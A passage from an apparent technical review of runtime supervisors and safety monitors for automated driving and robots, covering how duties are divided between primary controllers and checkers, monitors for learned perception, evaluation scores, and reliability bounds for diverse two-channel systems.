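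This rule avoids unnecessary takeovers but delays necessary ones. At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels 10 metres while the supervisor waits half a second to see whether the primary controller responds, and designers have to add that distance to the trigger threshold. The supervisor can shorten the wait by reading the primary controller's plan, but then it relies on information from the component it is supposed to check. It must also determine whether another driver caused the problem, which is much harder than measuring a gap. Törngren and colleagues called their work a position paper and problem formulation, and they had not tested the architecture when they published it. One of their main findings was that constraints covering all the relevant hazards are difficult to derive.

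### Who answers for performance limitations?

The open entries in the KTH table matter most for learned systems, whose worst errors often occur when nothing is broken. Engineers can repair a fault or add a spare component, but a performance limitation never disappears completely and may show only in particular conditions. Törngren and colleagues suggest that the supervisor could use simpler, more defensive perception, similar to today's emergency braking, to catch objects that the primary controller misses. However, it would also detect obstacles that are not there, and braking hard for them can cause an accident. Törngren and colleagues doubt that a supervisor can make up for all the primary controller's limitations, and mention "many lengthy discussions" about which functions to assign to each.

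The external constraints do not determine how to divide duties between the primary controller and the supervisor. They apply whatever the cause of the danger, so a supervisor could use them to catch some of the primary controller's perception errors. But if the supervisor also fails to detect the pedestrian, its risk estimate stays low and it does not intervene.

BMW gives the supervisor a much larger share of the duties. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the framework for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. In a simplified example, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. A "Comfort Channel" does the normal driving, while three simple channels, based on radar, camera and lidar, each check whether the automated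 car is keeping a safe distance for its speed. If at least two of the three request emergency braking, the car brakes.

The Comfort Channel in this example has no safety-critical duties. It may fail to react to the stopped vehicle, because the three simple channels are responsible for preventing the collision. They are also responsible for not braking without cause, so one of them alone cannot trigger the brakes.

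Werling and colleagues explain why this burden grows when the driver looks away. In a car with an attentive driver, a simple limit on steering force can prevent violent swerves, and the driver corrects milder errors. Without an attentive driver, the system must detect the danger reliably. In their illustrative example, it may fail in no more than one in two million encounters with a partly blocked lane. Testing the system as a whole would take about two million encounters without a failure, which is impractical on a road or a test track. If the system instead has three channels that fail mostly independently, each can be far less reliable, so engineers need much less data on each. The production car is somewhat more complicated because its Comfort Channel also considers safety constraints, and the car switches to a fallback trajectory if the Comfort Channel's trajectory violates two or more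 of the constraints from the individual sensor channels.

Sometimes it is best to give a duty to neither component. Werling and colleagues recommend removing automatic lane changes from a product if its sensors cannot make dangerous lane changes rare enough. BMW's approach probably benefits from similar restrictions. Keeping a safe distance and braking in time deal with a large share of the hazards in a slow traffic jam, but would not at a busy city junction.

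### Amazon's eight requirements

Negri derives the division of duties for Amazon's warehouse robots from a hazard analysis called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. Analysts first list the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls the system and identify how each command could cause a hazard, for example by being missing, wrong for the situation, too early, too late, or too long. They then look for scenarios that would produce these unsafe commands and write requirements to prevent them.

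Negri identifies nine unsafe commands. In one, the robot starts moving again with a person still 0.8 metres away, because the perception system's confidence has recovered. Some scenarios involve no broken parts. For example, the response delay reaches 180 milliseconds because a system designed for 20 robots is running 50.

The analysis leads to eight safety requirements. Negri leaves two with the existing controller: the 100-millisecond stop command, which must be on time in at least 95% of cases, and the detection of at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios. The new supervisor gets the other six:

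- It slows the robot if inputs are unfamiliar, accuracy drifts or a sensor degrades.
- It keeps human detection working when one type of sensor fails.
- It makes at least 95% of interventions effective, with fewer than 2% creating a new hazard.
- It confirms that safety commands arrive, and resends them if necessary.
- It keeps the robot's estimate of its own position accurate to within 0.2 metres.
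- It gives the human operator current safety indicators.

The division resembles KTH's, since the supervisor mostly monitors the system's health and the primary controller deals with people in the system's path. But Negri also makes the supervisor responsible for handling the performance limitations it can detect from unfamiliar data or falling accuracy.

A perception system that meets the 98% target could still miss hazards in up to 1,000 of the 50,000 scenarios. If the input looks ordinary and all sensors work, the supervisor has no duty under the six requirements to find a person the perception system has missed. When the input looks unfamiliar, the supervisor must slow the robot to 0.5 m/s within two seconds. A robot at full speed can travel more than 3 metres in that time, so this requirement cannot replace the emergency stop.

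Negri's slides list all eight requirements as satisfied, but this only means that the design addresses each one. The design is still a proposal, and Negri reported no field results.

### How much should the supervisor do?

Some designers want the supervisor only to prevent collisions. The best argument for this is that it keeps the supervisor small. The supervisor needs data on objects, distances and speeds, but no knowledge of routes or traffic rules, so engineers have a realistic chance of verifying it. A supervisor with few duties also has few occasions to interfere with normal driving. The weakness of this design is that some collisions begin with a mistake the supervisor does not check for. A car that runs a red light may have a clear road ahead until another car enters the junction from the side, and by then braking may be too late.

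At the other extreme, the supervisor can drive the car itself. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a supervisor for end-to-end driving systems, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into a planned path. ARGUS predicts the movements of the car and everything around it for the next three seconds. It checks for likely collisions, missed stop signs or red lights, and situations in which the car has stalled without good reason. If hazards persist over several predictions, ARGUS takes over and steers around obstacles. It returns control once the learned model's plans have been free of hazards for long enough. The KTH supervisor keeps control until the car has reached a minimal risk condition, although Törngren and colleagues mention handing control back as a possible extension.

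A supervisor that can drive the car itself can continue the journey and move the car out of a place where stopping is dangerous. In simulation, ARGUS prevented 64% of violations and raised the average driving score of three learned systems by 150%. An improvement that large suggests that the learned systems drove badly to begin with, so the gain would be smaller with a better primary controller. The deeper objection, from KTH, is that a supervisor that can reroute a car through traffic is itself a complex driving system, and somebody has to show that it is safe.

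The compromise is a checker with a separate fallback controller. The checker judges the primary controller's plan without having to produce one, and the fallback controller only needs to drive well enough to reach safety. The Autonomous, an industry network that the supplier TTTech Auto started in 2019, currently favours this design. Its working group on architecture compared published designs in a late 2023 report, which Fraunhofer IKS's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) summarises. The group rated designs on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and the handling of performance limitations. It sorted them into monolithic designs with one channel, symmetric designs with several equal channels, and asymmetric designs whose channels have different roles. The designs it rated most suitable shared the "Doer/Checker/Fallback" pattern. This pattern keeps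 a degraded form of driving available after a failure and makes it easier to divide the safety requirements among components of different integrity levels. Making the components independent enough remained a key difficulty.

The faults a checker catches depend heavily on how engineers install it. *SafeDSE* (2026), a method for choosing among such patterns, lists the faults that each one covers. A checker on the same processor as the primary controller can reject an implausible output, but *SafeDSE* does not count this pattern as covering a fault in that processor. It does count a checker on another processor as covering one. If engineers also implement the checker differently from the primary controller, it won't reproduce a systematic fault in the controller's implementation. Two systems with the same diagram and division of duties can therefore differ in whether a single fault disables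 both components.

There is some evidence that the compromise works but has a drawback. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a learned planner for a self-driving car with a fallback layer that replaces unsafe trajectories. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but it increased passive behaviour, such as driving too cautiously, by 29.5%. Most interventions came from basic checks, such as whether the planned path left the drivable surface or collided with another road user. These checks are simple to state, but they depend on knowing where the road is and predicting where other road users will go.

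### Who has the last word?

When General Motors and Waymo published safety reports in 2018 and 2017, both described duplicate systems and independent collision avoidance. Törngren and colleagues found little detail in them on how the cars resolved inconsistencies between duplicate channels. Later designs are more explicit. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, modelled the four reference architectures that The Autonomous had selected, for a car that drives itself on motorways without human supervision. (Two of the five authors work for TTTech Auto.) The models show how each architecture decides, and how it can fail:

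| Architecture | Who decides | How an unsafe command gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Triple modular redundancy | Two voters follow the majority of three full driving channels | Two failed channels agree on it, or it comes from the only channel still running |
| Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback | One checker judges both the primary and the fallback controller | The checker wrongly accepts it |
| Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback | The primary and the fallback controller each have their own checker | The checker of the controller in charge wrongly accepts it |
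| AD-EYE | The supervisor sets limits for the primary controller and switches to the fallback controller if it breaks them | The limits are too loose, or the fallback controller itself produces it |

Mohan and Törngren of KTH proposed AD-EYE in 2019. It splits the supervisor into structurally independent monitoring and fallback parts, so a fault in one need not disable the other. But nothing in the model checks the fallback controller's commands before the car executes them. The channel-wise design does check them, but it relies on a single checker for both controllers.

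In the channel-wise design and in AD-EYE, if the checker fails and sends no verdict, the car carries out a stored manoeuvre to reach a safe state, even though the primary controller may be driving correctly. In a voting design, if two of three channels remain and they disagree, the voters reject both and the car stops. If only one channel remains, however, the voters accept its commands even if they are wrong.

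Voting also works badly when there is more than one good answer. Drago and colleagues include disagreements between healthy channels in their model, because channels with different software may plan different paths through the same traffic. One channel might plan to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, and a car that averaged the two plans would hit it. The voters accept plans that are similar but not identical, and if no two plans are similar enough, the car abandons its journey even though nothing has failed.

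If three systems propose turning left, turning right and going straight on, there is no majority to follow. Mobileye (2024) uses this problem to argue for its own design, Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The Primary and the Fallback each propose a plan, and the Guardian only checks whether the Primary's plan is valid. If it is, the car follows the Primary, and otherwise it follows the Fallback. For a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, the result is the same as a majority vote. Suppose the camera is the Primary, the radar is the Guardian and the lidar is the Fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car does what they agree on. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, whose answer must match one of theirs.

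The design needs at least two errors before it makes a wrong choice. Either the Guardian accepts a bad plan from the Primary, or the car switches to the Fallback and the Fallback is wrong as well, after an error by the Primary or the Guardian. If each of the three fails with probability $\epsilon$ and the failures are independent, the probability of a wrong choice is

$$P = 3\epsilon^2 - 2\epsilon^3$$

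If each system has an error rate of one in a thousand, the combined error rate is about three in a million. Mobileye presents a general theorem that the combined error rate grows with the square of the individual rate. The formula assumes that the systems fail independently, so it no longer applies if fog blinds all three at once.

Letting any system demand a stop shifts some of the danger to the cars behind, because it causes more unnecessary braking, which is hazardous on a motorway. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* (2025), Mobileye's chief executive calculated that braking whenever any one of three sensors requests it would triple the unnecessary braking.

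Mobileye distinguishes between errors of perception and errors of driving policy. Engineers can measure how often each system makes a perception error, because questions such as whether there is a car ahead have factual answers. Whether to yield at a junction depends on a judgement about what other people will do, and two reasonable drivers may decide differently. For such decisions, Mobileye relies on the distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety instead of a comparison between drivers. This seems the better approach for supervisors in general, because a supervisor that checks whether the primary controller's plan is acceptable will reject far fewer good plans than one that checks whether the plan matches its own.

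In other situations, no option is acceptable. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes an architecture that chooses among several driving channels and a fallback trajectory according to their risk. Having more than one channel makes it more likely that at least one finds a way around the danger, so that the car does not have to use the fallback. But if every channel and the fallback face an almost immediate unreasonable risk, the selection logic chooses the fallback, even if one of the channels would expose people to less risk.

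## Can the supervisor detect what the primary controller misses?

The answer depends largely on how the supervisor perceives its surroundings. If it relies on the primary controller's perception, it has the same blind spots. A supervisor with its own, simpler perception can catch some of what the primary controller misses, but it usually detects less overall and raises more false alarms.

Jackson and colleagues explain the dilemma with three properties that a monitor should have. It should be verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for engineers to prove it correct or test it exhaustively. It should be tolerant, meaning it intervenes only when the proposed action is a real risk. It should also be sensitive, meaning it prevents collisions, rather than just softening them, in a wide range of typical conditions. A monitor could be sensitive by never letting the car move, or tolerant by never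 intervening, but to be both it needs good perception, which is probably too complex to verify.

Snow can make it hard for a simple monitor to detect obstacles. A lidar measures distances by bouncing laser pulses off objects, and some pulses come back from snowflakes. The monitor might brake only if at least 10% of the lidar points are too close, but it would then miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. A lower threshold would make the car brake for snow. The monitor could filter out the snowflakes first, but engineers would then have to verify the filter too.

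The Simplex architecture also has this problem, because it adds a second, simpler controller that uses the same processed sensor data as the first. A proof that the simpler controller is safe therefore relies on that data being correct.

### Separate sensors and plausibility checks

One option is to check the network's output against another sensor. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes a monitor that compares lidar points with a camera image in which the network has labelled each pixel with a category, such as road or building. If the shapes do not match, the labelling is probably wrong. Another monitor uses a second camera. If the network finds an object in one image but not in the other, it may have missed something.

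These comparisons work well for geometry, such as where an object is and how large it is, but they help little with recognition, since a distance measurement cannot confirm whether a speed sign shows 30 or 80. The two sensors also have to fail in different conditions, and even if they do, two networks trained on similar data may miss the same things.

Plausibility checks test whether the network's output makes sense, and they need no extra sensor. One such check raises an alarm if an object keeps appearing and disappearing in successive frames. Others compare objects with the sizes learned as normal for each part of the image, or turn rules of the highway code into logical tests. Such checks are useful against erratic errors, but a pedestrian whom the network never detects would not trigger the alarm for disappearing objects. Jackson and colleagues point out that a failing controller can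 still pass a collection of sanity checks.

Designers can also combine several methods. Ferreira and colleagues describe a simulated aircraft that taxied under the control of a neural network. Four monitors, which drew on different sensors, conventional image processing and a check for unfamiliar images, kept the aircraft on the runway in every test case where the network would have steered it off. The result is encouraging, but a taxiing aircraft, unlike one in flight, can respond to almost any alarm by braking.

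### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose an architecture called certified control, which keeps the complex perception but does not rely on its conclusions being correct. The primary controller must submit each proposed action with a certificate containing evidence that the action is safe. A small monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient. As in Sha's sorting example, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it.

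A certificate contains the proposed action, a selection of sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them, such as the position of the lane lines. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the primary controller can choose which to submit but cannot alter or invent them.

To drive straight ahead, the controller has to show that there is no obstacle within the car's stopping distance. It filters out the lidar points that look like snow and submits some of the rest. The monitor then makes three checks:

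- Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- The points extend to all four edges of a rectangle that represents the cross-section of the lane.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

The monitor does not need to recognise an obstacle to catch the controller's mistake about it. Suppose the limits allow gaps of 10 centimetres horizontally and 20 vertically. An obstacle larger than this in both directions must block at least one of the laser's paths through the rectangle. If the controller overlooks the obstacle and includes a point on it, the monitor rejects the certificate because the point is too close. If the controller mistakes the obstacle for snow and leaves those points out, the monitor rejects the certificate because the gap is too large.

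Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out these checks correctly. They also used Z3, a program that tests logical formulas, to confirm the geometric argument for up to 100 points. They then tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car. The monitor accepted certificates when confetti fell in front of the car to imitate snow and the way ahead was clear. When they changed the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables representing fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate and prevented the unsafe action.

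The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the part of the controller that produced the certificates. This ratio may overstate the saving, because 2,064 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries and only 98 generate the certificates. Still, engineers do not have to verify the libraries, and a real car's perception system would be far larger. The lidar experiment also left out the signatures, but in a separate timing test, a simple signing scheme took 1.4 milliseconds for 100 points, so signing should be fast enough.

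A second certificate covers lane lines in camera images. The monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and that they match bright markings or edges in the image. Jackson and colleagues tested it on recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance system, and it caught several wrong lane lines. But it rejected one line because the paint was faded, and it could not confirm lines hidden behind queuing cars. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for a production car.

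Sunlight reflected from a concrete barrier can look like a lane line, and Jackson and colleagues suspect that this is why a Tesla almost hit a barrier. They added lidar points to the certificate to show that the lines lie on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected the lines. However, the controller calculates the position of the ground without supplying evidence for it, so engineers have to trust that calculation too.

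The lidar certificate also has limits. It cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it may miss a tall, thin pole. Thin horizontal objects far ahead are especially difficult to detect because the lidar's rows spread apart with distance. The certificate also shows only that the lane is clear now, and a pedestrian on the kerb may step into it a second later.

The monitor will also stop a car on a clear road if a bug prevents the controller from producing a good certificate. Jackson and colleagues consider this reasonable in principle but admit that it becomes a problem when the intervention is itself risky. They also assume that a logical argument can justify the main controller's decisions, which is doubtful for an end-to-end network.

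Certified control is thus most convincing when the evidence is physical, as it is for empty space. Jackson and colleagues consider the certificate for lane lines inherently less trustworthy because lane lines are a social convention. For many recognition tasks, there is no known simple way to check the answer, so designers try to estimate when the network is likely to be wrong.

### Monitors for learned perception

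*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) sorts these monitors by the kind of problem they look for.

A domain monitor checks whether the system is outside its operational design domain. For an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway, the monitor might check that the aircraft is within three nautical miles of the runway and on a normal approach path. It usually applies fixed rules to readings such as position and speed, so engineers have a realistic chance of verifying it. It does not detect errors that the network makes within the domain.

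A data monitor checks whether an input is "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. Simple monitors measure properties such as brightness. They are good at detecting a faulty camera or a change in the weather, but poor at detecting unfamiliar content, such as an overturned truck in a sharp, well-lit picture. More complex monitors use a second network, trained to reconstruct normal images, and raise an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. But two networks can learn different features from the same data, so one may fail on an image that the other handles well.

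A model monitor checks for signs that the network is wrong about the current input. It may examine the values inside the network, its confidence score or the consistency of its outputs. It may also run the network several times with different parts switched off and treat large differences between the answers as a sign of uncertainty. These repeated runs take extra computing time, which a moving vehicle may not have.

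Networks often handle unusual inputs correctly. A network may find a runway in fog even if it has never seen fog in training, and a data monitor that rejects the image then discards a correct answer. A network can also fail on an image that looks ordinary. Data monitors are therefore only a rough guide to errors, and researchers who test them on how well they recognise unusual images may overestimate how much safety they add.

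In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) trained a monitor on how poor images affect a network's accuracy. They added 25 combinations of haze and blur to 4,110 pictures of speed signs and measured how accurately an existing network read them. If accuracy was at least 70%, they labelled the conditions as suitable for normal driving. Between 40% and 70%, the car would have to limit its speed, and below 40% it would have to end autonomous driving. The monitor, a second network, learned to predict these labels from the images and was right 92% of the time.

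That figure is probably too optimistic for a real road. The researchers shuffled the pictures before splitting them into training and test sets, so differently degraded copies of the same sign almost certainly appeared in both. The labels also describe average accuracy at a given level of haze and blur, not whether the network read a particular sign correctly. Under the chosen thresholds, the car could drive normally while the network misread up to 30% of signs.

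### Measuring benefits and costs

Since a monitor can both prevent errors and discard correct answers, its accuracy alone says little about its value. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three scores:

$$SG = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{f,m} - R^S_f\right], \quad RH = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{f,m}\right], \quad AC = \mathbb{E}\left[R^M_f - R^M_{f,m}\right]$$

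$R^S$ measures how safe the system is after a prediction, and $R^M$ measures its progress on its task. The subscript $f$ stands for the network alone, $f,m$ for the network with its monitor, and $f^*$ for perfect perception. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the situations the system may encounter. Safety gain ($SG$) is the danger that the monitor removes, residual hazard ($RH$) is the danger that remains, and availability cost ($AC$) is the useful work that the monitor prevents.

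In the simplest case, every wrong answer is equally dangerous and every correct one equally useful. Suppose a network gives wrong answers for 100 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 150 of its answers, 60 wrong and 90 correct. The monitor's safety gain is 0.06, its residual hazard 0.04 and its availability cost 0.09. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the danger without a monitor, here 0.10. A monitor that rejected every answer would have a residual hazard of zero but an availability cost of 0.90. A useful baseline is a monitor that rejects 150 answers at random, which would have an expected safety gain of 0.015.

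Counting images can still misrepresent how the whole system behaves. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations of a car with an emergency brake and a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare. A monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or detected objects appeared implausibly. Measured frame by frame, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of only 0.065.

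The results were much worse when measured by accidents and driving time. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs had accidents. The monitor prevented only half of these and reduced availability by 80%. The simulated car did not move again after it had braked, so one false alarm could eliminate most of a run's driving time. A real car could resume its journey, so it would lose less time.

A false alarm can also reduce safety directly. In another experiment, a drone chose an emergency landing site from a camera image, and its monitor could reject sites that seemed dangerous. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when measured on individual sites but only 0.108 when measured on where the drone landed, partly because rejecting a good site could leave the drone without a safe alternative.

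### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used these scores to compare a domain monitor, a data monitor and a model monitor on the task of detecting a runway in images from a landing aircraft. The images came from LARD, a public collection, and many of them were synthetic. Of its 12,212 training images, 64% were within their chosen operational design domain. They removed the rest and trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways, keeping another 1,458 images of 5 runways for validation. The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

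The domain monitor checked the aircraft's distance, approach angles and orientation against fixed limits. It could not check for clear daylight, which the domain also required, because the data had no weather information. The data monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and pixel randomness (entropy), and rejected images with extreme values. The model monitor recorded the range of values in the network's last layer for correct detections in training, and rejected detections whose values fell outside it.

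An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or found one that did not exist. This happened in 20.2% of the images. In the results below, the last column follows from the published scores:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
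| Data | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Model | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| Domain and data | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| Domain and model | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| Data and model | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

The model monitor was clearly the best of the three, with about the same safety gain as the others and less than half the loss of availability. The domain and data monitors did little better than chance, since the network would have been wrong on about 20% of the rejected images even if they had been chosen at random. This is a harsh test of the domain monitor, because an operator may want to reject every image from outside the approved conditions, even when the network is right.

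Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the three kinds complement each other. However, the monitors also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The combined safety gain is also slightly below the 0.102 expected if the three monitors caught errors independently. Adding monitors reduced the danger, but much of the reduction came from rejecting more images.

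In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three levels. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the domain monitor could not detect the change and they left it out. At the strongest level, the scores for safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, in that order, were:

| Degradation | Images the network got wrong | Data monitor | Model monitor |
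|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 61% | 0.605 / 0.000 / 0.395 | 0.204 / 0.401 / 0.098 |
| Defocus blur | 62% | 0.616 / 0.000 / 0.384 | 0.130 / 0.486 / 0.154 |
| Fog | 29% | 0.281 / 0.012 / 0.666 | 0.080 / 0.213 / 0.090 |
| Frosted blur | 41% | 0.284 / 0.124 / 0.433 | 0.083 / 0.324 / 0.104 |
| Random noise | 82% | 0.816 / 0.000 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.769 / 0.085 |

The model monitor now missed most of the errors. Under the strongest noise, it rejected only 6% of the wrong images but 46% of the correct ones, which is much worse than rejecting images at random. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the network's internal values, so whatever disturbs the network can disturb the monitor too. The monitor may also have failed because it examines the values that belong to a detected runway, and there may be none to examine when the network detects nothing. That would be a serious weakness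 in a supervisor meant to find missed objects.

The data monitor's low residual hazard overstates how well it detects errors. In five of the fifteen degraded test sets, it rejected every image, so no error could get through. In the heaviest fog, it rejected 95% of the images, although the network was still right on 71% of them. Under moderate frosted blur, the network's error rate almost doubled to 39%, but the monitor still rejected only 19% of images, as it had in the original test. Adding the model monitor helped in some milder conditions, such as light defocus blur, where it raised the safety gain from 0.073 to 0.105.

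Dario and colleagues recommend running the monitors in sequence, so that the data monitor removes clearly abnormal images before the model monitor examines the rest. They argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for degraded images because these are rare, but they conclude that current monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the method, so better ones may score higher. They also judged each image separately, so it is still unclear how often a real landing would have to be abandoned.

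### How researchers test monitors

Most other evaluations reveal even less about the whole system. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues report that researchers often test monitors by mixing two standard image collections or adding artificial noise, and then measuring how well the monitor recognises the unfamiliar images. Test data and scores vary so much between studies that Ferreira and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about which methods work best. Monitors based on confidence scores have shown promise at recognising unusual inputs but do worse at finding actual errors.

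Independent tests have sometimes contradicted the original results. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on 79 datasets with new object classes, noise, severe sensor failures, shifts in the data and deliberate attacks. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. Newer methods may do better, but the runway experiment suggests the problem remains.

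A common test score is the share of bad inputs that a monitor detects when it accepts 95% of good ones. At that setting, a monitor checking ten camera images a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Vardal and colleagues suggest waiting for several suspicious images before raising a warning, since too many false alarms may lead people to ignore the monitor or switch it off. Waiting for three in a row would take another 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres. Waiting would also help less if the same glare or fog affected all three images.

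Tests are more informative when the monitor's alarms change what the vehicle does. The survey cites evidence that simulations of a complete system reveal safety violations that tests on stored images miss. But simulations differ from the real world, and on a real road nobody knows the correct answers until people have labelled the recordings.

Ferreira and colleagues recommend using the hazard analysis to decide which errors a monitor must catch. A network that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may not change what the car does, but one that misses a pedestrian in the car's path can kill someone. The danger of an obstacle detection error also depends on the car's speed and its distance from other vehicles. A monitor that focused on the dangerous combinations could ignore many harmless errors, but the survey found no monitors for learned perception designed this way.

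## How much of the safety claim can rest on the supervisor?

Suppose a primary controller creates a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours, and its supervisor misses one dangerous situation in 1,000. If these failures were independent, multiplying the two rates would give one accident in 10 million hours. Engineers could then test the two components separately, which would take far less driving than measuring such a low accident rate directly.

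Designers of redundant sensors already reason this way. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the probability that two independent sensing systems both fail as $p^2$ if each fails with probability $p$. Mobileye calculates the probability of missing an object by multiplying the probabilities for its two perception subsystems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar.

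Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities is correct only if the channels fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* why this is often not the case, even if separate teams build the channels. Some situations are hard for any design, so a failure in one channel is a sign that the situation is hard and that the other may fail too.

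For example, suppose that 1% of situations are hard, that the controller and the supervisor each fail in a tenth of these, and that neither fails in any other situation. Each then fails in one situation in 1,000 overall, and multiplying gives one joint failure in a million. But both fail in one in 100 of the hard situations, which is one in 10,000 of all situations. The true risk is 100 times higher than the product. In general,

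$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the average failure probabilities, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the probabilities in a particular situation. The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both channels. Engineers typically don't know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

Learned components can make correlated errors too. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) found such errors in at least some pairs of networks that performed the same vision task. The correlation remained when the networks had separate training data, architectures and training, and even when they were trained to make independent errors.

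### A bound for a simple monitor

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance for monitors that are simple enough. The idea goes back to the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's main shutdown system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", and they ask how likely it is to be imperfect instead of how often it fails.

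A perfect monitor never misses a violation of its safety property, however long it runs. An imperfect one would miss a violation in at least one situation. The argument then takes two steps:

$$P(\text{controller fails, monitor misses it}) \le P(\text{controller fails, monitor imperfect})$$

$$= P(\text{controller fails}) \times P(\text{monitor imperfect})$$

The inequality holds because only an imperfect monitor can miss a failure. The multiplication is valid because a hidden fault in the monitor doesn't change the controller's chance of failing in the next hour. Hard situations no longer matter, since whether a monitor is perfect doesn't depend on the situation it faces. The result is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure.

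In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and one estimate may influence the other. If the controller fails in testing, for instance, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust the monitor less as well. Littlewood and Rushby think that assessors can plausibly keep the two estimates separate, because a complex controller and a simple monitor differ so much in purpose and design. They put everything the two share, such as sensors, into a term of its own:

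$$\text{dangerous failures per hour} \le M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1}$$

$M_1$ is the rate of dangerous failures due to shared mechanisms, $F_A$ is the controller's rate of all other dangerous failures, and $P_{B1}$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting them. If $F_A$ is $10^{-4}$ per hour, $P_{B1}$ is $10^{-3}$ and $M_1$ is $10^{-6}$ per hour, the bound is $10^{-6} + 10^{-7}$, or $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour.

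Without a monitor, the rate would be about $10^{-4}$, so the monitor reduces it roughly 90-fold. Shared causes account for 91% of the remaining rate. Reducing the probability that the monitor is imperfect tenfold would lower the bound only to $1.01 \times 10^{-6}$, while halving the shared causes would lower it to $0.6 \times 10^{-6}$. Once a monitor is fairly good, engineers gain more by giving it its own sensors and power supply than by proving more about its code.

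Assessors can base $P_{B1}$ on a formal specification, a proof that the code satisfies it, and tests that produce no failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ credible. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and developers must then replace the monitor.

If assessors cannot keep their estimates separate, they can multiply the claims and add the doubts, a more cautious rule that Littlewood and Povyakalo developed for two-channel shutdown systems. For example, if assessors are 95% confident that the main channel fails in fewer than one in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the probability of an imperfect backup is below one in 10,000, they can be 85% confident that the whole system fails in fewer than one in 100 million demands.

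### False interventions need a stronger claim

A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong, for which Littlewood and Rushby derive a matching bound:

$$\text{false interventions per hour} \le M_2 + F_{B2|np} \times P_{B2}$$

$M_2$ covers false interventions due to shared mechanisms. $P_{B2}$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, and $F_{B2|np}$ is how often an imperfect monitor would make such interventions.

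This bound is harder for the monitor to meet because it doesn't include the controller's failure rate. A monitor can miss a hazard only when the controller creates one, which in the example above happens once in 10,000 hours, but it can raise a false alarm at any time. If an imperfect monitor intervened falsely once an hour, a $P_{B2}$ of $10^{-3}$ would still allow one false intervention in 1,000 hours, even without shared causes.

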